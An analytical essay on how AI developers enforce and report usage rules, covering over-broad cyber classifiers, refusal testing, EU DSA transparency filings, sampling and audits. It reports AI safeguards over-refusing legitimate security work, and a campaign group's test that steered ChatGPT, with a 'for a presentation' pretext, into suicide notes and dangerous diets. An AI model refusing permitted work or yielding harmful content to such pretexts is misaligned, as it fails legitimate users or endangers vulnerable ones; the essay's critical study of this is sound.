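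Most of the evidence that developers publish also favors stricter rules, because every threat report gives new reasons to forbid something. There is no regular report on useful work that a rule prevented, so the public case for loosening a rule is usually a sentence about complaints or an example about voter information. Anthropic has still loosened its political rules twice, in September 2025 and November 2026. This is decent evidence that the company can recognize when it has forbidden too much, though the first version had been in force for at least a year before it was loosened.

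### Why faults are easier to show than merits

A single well-documented case can expose a fault in a rule. Suppose a hospital's security team can't get help analyzing the ransomware on its own machines, and the developer confirms that the classifier worked as intended. That case shows that the rule has a serious drawback, even if readers don't know how many other hospitals had the same experience.

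One bad result isn't always enough to show that a rule is unsound, because every general rule handles some cases badly. A speed limit, for example, slows careful drivers even on empty roads. The hospital's case counts against the rule only if a workable alternative would have let the hospital through without also helping too many attackers. Even so, the case gives critics a specific example to argue about.

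To confirm that a rule is sound, someone would have to search thoroughly for harmful conduct it permits and useful work it prevents, and find little of either. Outsiders can't search a developer's conversations.

Some invented probabilities show how unequal the two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose a reader initially thinks that a rule is equally likely to be good or bad. A good rule has a 10% chance of causing a public embarrassment within a year, and a bad one has a 40% chance. If there is an embarrassment, the probability that the rule is good falls to 20%:

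*0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.40) = 20%*

If the year passes quietly, the probability rises only to 60%:

*0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%*

Most bad rules would also have gone a year without embarrassment, and secrecy makes such a year even less informative. If secrecy cut the chance of embarrassment to 5% for a good rule and 15% for a bad one, a year without embarrassment would raise the probability that the rule was good from 50% to 53%. The yearly counts of orders under section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act looked unremarkable for years while the government collected practically everyone's telephone records.

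### What figures can and can't settle

Figures can help show whether a rule is sound by measuring how effective it is, how much it burdens users, and how consistently the developer applies it. To assess effectiveness, a developer could estimate how many attackers a rule stops, though some will switch to a weaker competitor, as Zhipu's employees did. The burden includes both the blocks and the effort of getting them lifted. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. To check consistency, testers could send the same request from a small company's account and a large bank's account, and compare the answers.

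Figures can't settle the parts of the question that concern what the rule is trying to achieve. In the example of the two developers, the first classifier wrongly flags 5% of defenders' requests. If it also catches only half of the attackers' requests, the broad rule stops 450 more requests from attackers and blocks 89,100 more from defenders, or about 200 for each extra attacker's request. That could be acceptable if the rule prevents an attack on a power grid, but absurd if it only prevents the defacement of a restaurant's website. Better data would make the estimate of 200 more accurate, but people would still have to decide how many blocked requests from defenders were too many.

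They also have to decide which harms count. Anthropic's new rule against cruelty towards its models is an unusually clear example. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, interprets the rule as a modest precaution in case AI systems turn out to have some moral status. Anthropic could publish how many conversations Claude ended because of abuse, and how few of those it ended by mistake, but these figures would not help readers tell whether the rule had protected anyone from harm.

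Access decisions also raise the question of whose interests weigh most. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders get it. Besides an applicant's honesty, Anthropic considers the risk that someone could compel the organization to share its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Approval rates would show how these judgments affect different applicants, but only the reasons for the judgments could justify the difference.

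The *Usage Policy* describes Anthropic's rules as striking "an optimal balance" between enabling benefits and reducing harms, but nobody can check this without knowing how much weight the company gave to each. Anthropic can also agree to different rules for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls making cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Until developers solve it, they have to decide whether to block or allow doubtful requests, which could come from attackers or defenders. Anthropic chose to block them with Fable 5's safety margin, and it acknowledges in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This is fairer than treating every blocked user as a suspect, but blocked users still don't get an answer.

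The analyst's test file is one of these doubtful cases. The current Usage Policy forbids bypassing security controls such as endpoint protection, which includes antivirus software, "without authorization". It makes an exception for lawful security testing on systems the user owns or has permission to test, which seems to cover her. But Anthropic's list for Fable 5 prohibits antivirus evasion. Blocking her was correct if the list takes priority over the policy, and an error otherwise. Reading about more blocks would not tell her which text takes priority.

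### Testing the model from outside

Outsiders don't need the developer's figures to expose an overbroad rule. Sending requests to the model and seeing which ones it blocks works very well. If a tester sent 20 typical defensive requests to each of the two developers, she could expect the first to block none and the second to block about 19. Because she would have chosen the requests herself, the result wouldn't depend on either developer's definition of an error. Anthropic's policy doesn't forbid testers from sending ordinary, permitted requests and counting the refusals.

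Rare mistakes take far more work to find. If a model wrongly refuses one permitted request in 1,000, a tester has to send about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. She also can't easily tell how common such requests are in real use, so the refusal rate she measures may be very different from what most users experience.

Testing whether a rule is too narrow is harder still, because the tester has to ask for things that might be harmful. If the model answers, the rule may have a gap, or the classifier may have missed the request. If the model refuses and she tries to get around the safeguards, she breaks the Usage Policy, which forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy also forbids using several accounts to get around safeguards and returning through another account after a ban. A researcher who wanted to find out how many violations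 lead to a ban therefore could not repeat the experiment after being banned without breaking the policy again.

Some testers do have permission. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names several organizations that have evaluated its models, including METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. For political rules, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* mentions three outside groups helping to review how its models handle free expression. These arrangements allow more thorough tests, but they depend on the developer whose rules are being examined.

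Even a good test's results may not apply to other users or stay accurate for long. A tester with Defense Access should be blocked less often than someone on a free plan, and the developer can change a threshold the day after the test ends.

The tester also sees what the system did but not why. If it refuses 19 of her 20 requests, the developer may have written a broad rule, set a wide safety margin or trained a poor classifier. Each cause would produce the same refusals but need a different remedy. Engineers can improve a poor classifier without changing the rule. If the developer meant to block her, she has to persuade it that the rule is wrong, which she can't do properly without knowing the developer's reasons.

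## Outside checks and measures that would say more

An outside tester can count a model's refusals, but she can't check whether Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts without the company's records or a second set of figures to compare with the published ones. European law provides some of both, though mostly for social media.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry or store what other people put online. Chatbots don't fit that description well, because the company's own model writes the answers. Other parts of the service fit better, such as web search, links to shared conversations, and public catalogues of custom chatbots built by users.

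The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that, since February 2024, companies covered by the law have had to report on their content moderation at least once a year. They must disclose government orders, the measures they took, how much content they removed, and "the accuracy and rate of error" of their automated systems. The last item is close to the classifier error rates that AI developers now publish only in scattered documents.

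The European Commission later added standard spreadsheets for these reports, and companies filed the first ones in February 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives "comprehensive and comparable reporting" as their purpose.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI filed

Anthropic's filing covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA. Anthropic says in its overview that the template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai" and that it supplied data as far as was reasonably practicable. The filing includes web addresses that Anthropic had its search provider block.

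This filing is of little use for checking Anthropic's half-yearly ban totals, because the totals cover different months and aren't limited to Europe or to those features. At most, a reader could confirm that the number of European bans doesn't exceed the 2.14 million bans Anthropic reported for all of 2025.

OpenAI's filing covers the whole of 2025 and more services, including ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the spreadsheets. OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension of service, so a ChatGPT user in Europe who received only a warning is in the same column as people who lost access. OpenAI also counts each measure separately, so removing a file and closing its owner's account count as two measures.

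The waiting times are also easy to misread because, for each broad category of complaint, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of complaints. Suppose a category has two subcategories, one with 997 complaints that each took one hour and another with three that each took 99 hours. The published median for the category would be 50 hours, although nearly everyone waited one hour.

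The reporting template was meant to allow comparison, but OpenAI reasonably warns that its data "may not be directly comparable across services or reporting periods", because products, users, legal duties and methods differ.

OpenAI's 2024 filing had a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but the section included no error rate. The standard template requires figures for accuracy, precision and recall.

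### What the template achieved for social media

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the totals in eight platforms' first standardized reports, covering July to December 2025, with the platforms' entries in a public EU database. The platforms submit an entry each time they restrict someone's content or account, and the comparison covers all 630 million entries for the period.

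The two records should describe the same actions. Here are some of the results for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against violations of their terms:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
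| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some of these gaps probably come from labelling. The template defines "own initiative" as any action that didn't follow a government order or a formal notice of illegal content. Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* found that most large platforms put nearly all their database entries under this heading, but Snapchat attributed 72% of its entries to formal notices and X attributed all of its entries to another kind of notification. Different platforms could therefore record the same user complaint in different columns.

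People reading the same filings can report different totals. Maynard gives Snapchat's own-initiative total as 11.3 million, while Trujillo and colleagues give 19.8 million for the same half-year. They may have added up different rows, or Snapchat may have revised its file.

The error rates were no easier to compare. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, to two decimal places, but only 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content and 0.15% recall. If YouTube measured accuracy, recall and precision on the same material, about 1,080 of every 100,000 items broke a rule and its automated system caught about two of them. The system would still be 98.9% accurate, because nearly everything it left alone was within the rules. YouTube may have meant something else by recall, but then its figure can't be compared with Facebook's.

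Denominators were also a problem. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Google, which owns YouTube, says it may have overcounted because of limits on tracking people across devices. An AI developer that published its user count would have to explain how it handled the same problem.

Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness in all eight platforms' reporting, and they advise against large-scale comparisons without further checks. Their results don't support the European Commission's March 2026 claim, in *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, that it was now possible to "easily compare" the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The researchers tested the reporting, not the moderation, so a platform with messy figures may still moderate well.

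The template made the mistakes much easier to find, because researchers could compare the files with a program instead of reading eight differently organized reports. But the most revealing checks also needed the database, which is a second public record. Anthropic's worldwide ban totals have no such record to check them against, so errors in them would be harder to notice.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

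On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September.

The designation brings much stronger checks. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that OpenAI must assess the serious risks its service creates, undergo an independent audit every year, and give regulators data on demand. OpenAI will also have to publish moderation reports every six months instead of every year. Researchers approved by a national regulator will be able to request internal data to study such risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate.

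These duties hadn't begun by late November, at least by the Commission's timetable. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gave OpenAI four months, until January 2027. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, but that would be only three months. OpenAI's first report under the new rules is due by about the end of February 2027. The first audit may not be public until spring 2028, if the auditor finishes a year after the duties begin and OpenAI takes the full three months it has to publish the result.

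The audit may also miss much of what ChatGPT does. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the new duties as applying to the search function, and expects many questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* (2026) reports a complaint from Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who worked on the DSA, that the strictest duties don't cover risks from the chatbot itself. If OpenAI banned someone over a conversation about malware that didn't involve a web search, the auditor might have no reason to look at the case.

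Claude isn't subject to these duties. Anthropic reported on a help page that it had "well below" 45 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to October 2025. Claude has grown since then, so the duties could apply to it later.

Experience with social media suggests that audits cover enforcement figures. KPMG, an accountancy firm that reviewed the audits for 2024, lists transparency reporting among the areas where companies repeatedly struggled to comply.

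### Other laws, voluntary codes and a transparency index

American states offer less of a check on chatbots. New York requires social media companies to report to its attorney general on how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism, harassment and foreign political interference. Maynard's *New York Social Media Terms-of-Service Reports* lists 29 filings for the second half of 2025, from companies such as Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Discord. This is the right kind of information, but the law covers social media, so it presumably doesn't apply to private conversations with Claude.

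California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymized summaries of these incidents. The law would cover a misuse case that led to a catastrophe, but it doesn't require counts of banned accounts, overturned bans or wrongly blocked requests.

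The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap because it does not require developers to disclose how often they block legitimate requests. Companies that sign it agree to document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most capable models also agree to assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

Some pressure comes from academics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including how they enforce their usage policies and how often. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. The researchers changed many of the criteria and the mix of companies, so the fall exaggerates any change in behavior, but most companies scored in both years did worse.

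Anthropic and OpenAI were both in the middle group, which averaged 36. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except the two on data retention and rewards for finding flaws. So if OpenAI received credit for disclosing how often it enforces its policy, Anthropic did too.

The index gives points for disclosure, and its scorers don't check company logs, so a company could earn a point for an inaccurate count. But usage was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, which confirms that missing denominators are a general problem.

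### Twenty reports to OpenAI

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, checked part of OpenAI's enforcement more simply, by sending the company complaints and waiting for replies.

CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers opened a ChatGPT account in September 2025 as Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. In one conversation they asked about self-harm and suicide, and in another about eating disorders. When the model did not readily answer, they sometimes added that the answer was for a presentation. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

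The next day, the researchers used OpenAI's form for European users to report the 20 answers they considered most harmful. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without identifying which report it was answering. CCDH also objected that the reply didn't address the harmful answers or offer further steps. CCDH's account doesn't include a response from OpenAI to these findings.

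The test measured only whether OpenAI replied. OpenAI may have reviewed all 20 reports without writing back, or treated them as one case because they came from the same account on the same day. Even if the reports had been independent, one reply in 20 would be compatible with a true reply rate from about 0.1% to 25%. The sample is also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous answers, because the researchers steered the conversations and picked the worst results.

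The silence is still a reasonable ground for complaint. The DSA requires companies to acknowledge formal notices of illegal content and tell the sender what they decided. OpenAI could argue that this duty didn't apply because a dangerous diet plan isn't illegal. But a child who reports a dangerous answer is unlikely to know that distinction and would reasonably expect a reply.

Tests like this can reveal problems that a company's own statistics miss. For example, a median time to act can look excellent if it excludes complaints that nobody acted on. A larger test could send hundreds of reports from different accounts, in several languages and over several months, and include some reports of harmless answers to see whether the company can distinguish them from harmful ones. The testers would know what they had sent, so they could compare the outcomes with the company's published figures.

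### Estimating how much misuse gets through

Social media companies estimate how many violations they miss by having people label a random sample of activity. They use the labels to estimate prevalence, the share of all activity that breaks a rule. Facebook, for example, samples views of posts. For the third quarter of 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech.

A chatbot developer could sample conversations in the same way. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find eight violations. The usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

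*8 ± 1.96 × √8 ≈ 8 ± 5.5*

So the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 13.5 per 10,000. A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly:

| Conversations sampled | Violations found | Estimate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 8 ± 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 8 ± 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 8 ± 0.6 |

The method takes far more of reviewers' time when violations are rarer. OpenAI forecast that harassment would occur at a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6. To estimate the prevalence of violations that rare to within 10%, reviewers would need to read about 4.5 million turns, which would take about 74,000 hours at a minute each.

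A classifier can reduce the work by pointing reviewers to the conversations most likely to contain violations. Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations and the classifier marks 100,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers read 5,000 of the marked conversations and find 250 violations, which suggests 5,000 among all the marked ones. They also read 5,000 of the other 9.9 million and find a single violation, which suggests another 1,980. The estimated prevalence is about seven per 10,000, and the classifier's estimated recall is:

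*5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 1,980) ≈ 72%*

This estimate measures recall in real use, which fixed test sets can't do, but here it depends heavily on one conversation. If the reviewers had found no violations in the unmarked sample, the estimate would be 100%, and if they had found three, it would be 46%. The developer should therefore devote much of its effort to reviewing conversations that the classifier did not mark, and publish the estimate's margin of error.

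Reading those conversations intrudes on users' privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. Social media companies mostly avoid this problem when they sample public posts. If eight conversations in a random sample of 10,000 broke the rules, reviewers would also read 9,992 that didn't.

Developers could protect privacy by removing names, or by having a model label conversations first so that reviewers read only the ones it flags. But reviewers would still have to read the model's false alarms, which could be numerous, and would never see the violations it missed. Sampling only users who had agreed to it would protect everyone else's privacy, but someone planning a crime would probably decline.

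Prevalence is also a poorer measure of harm for chatbots than for social media. Facebook counts views because a hateful post does more damage when more people see it. With chatbots, one conversation that helps someone make a weapon could do more harm than thousands that produce spam. Developers should therefore report each kind of violation separately and use other evidence for the rarest and most dangerous kinds, such as the results of paying testers to attack their safeguards.

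Sampling banned accounts would be cheaper and less intrusive, since the company has already accused their owners of breaking its rules. If outside reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans from early 2026 and found 50 mistakes, the error rate would be 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. That would mean between about 420,000 and 720,000 mistaken bans, a much narrower range than the 42,000 to 1.2 million estimated from appeals.

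### An auditor who can read the secret rules

Sampling still depends on labels, and labellers who follow the developer's unpublished criteria will repeat any mistake in those criteria. An auditor with access to the criteria could check whether they match the published policy.

In an outside audit, a developer would let the auditor read its classifier criteria, thresholds and ban triggers in confidence. The auditor would compare them with the policy and look for secret rules that are stricter. She would also run her own test requests, review a random sample of bans, and recalculate the published totals from the company's logs. She would then publish her conclusions without the details that attackers could use.

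The DSA already uses a version of this arrangement. Auditors of very large services can demand access to internal data, and they issue a verdict of positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version, but it must send the complete report to the regulator and explain what it removed. The regulator can therefore check what the company keeps secret, while developers' internal appeals provide no such outside check.

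An audit could answer questions that more statistics would not. An auditor could determine whether Anthropic's cybersecurity list overrides the Usage Policy's exception for authorized testing, and therefore whether blocking the analyst was correct. An auditor could also check whether a changed threshold caused some of the rise in bans, or whether a retrained classifier made the attackers in Anthropic's study look more dangerous.

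A weakness of audits is that the public has to trust the auditor. Under the DSA, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to upset its client. The law limits the other work an auditor can do for the company and forbids fees that depend on the result, but these rules can't entirely remove the incentive. An auditor with little experience of computer security might also accept the company's view of which requests are dangerous. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor and including people who work in cyber defense on the team.

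Audits also make thresholds harder to keep secret, since every auditor who learns one could leak it. A developer could limit this risk by showing the rules only on its own premises. It should also keep a dated record of threshold changes for the next auditor to inspect.

The wording of the auditor's verdict matters too. The analyst would learn little from "The safeguards comply with the policy," because she couldn't tell which reading of the policy the auditor had used. She would learn more from "The system blocks 6% of the malware analysis that the policy permits, and blocked requests of this kind do not count towards a ban." An auditor could publish that sentence without revealing the classifier's threshold or how many violations lead to a ban.
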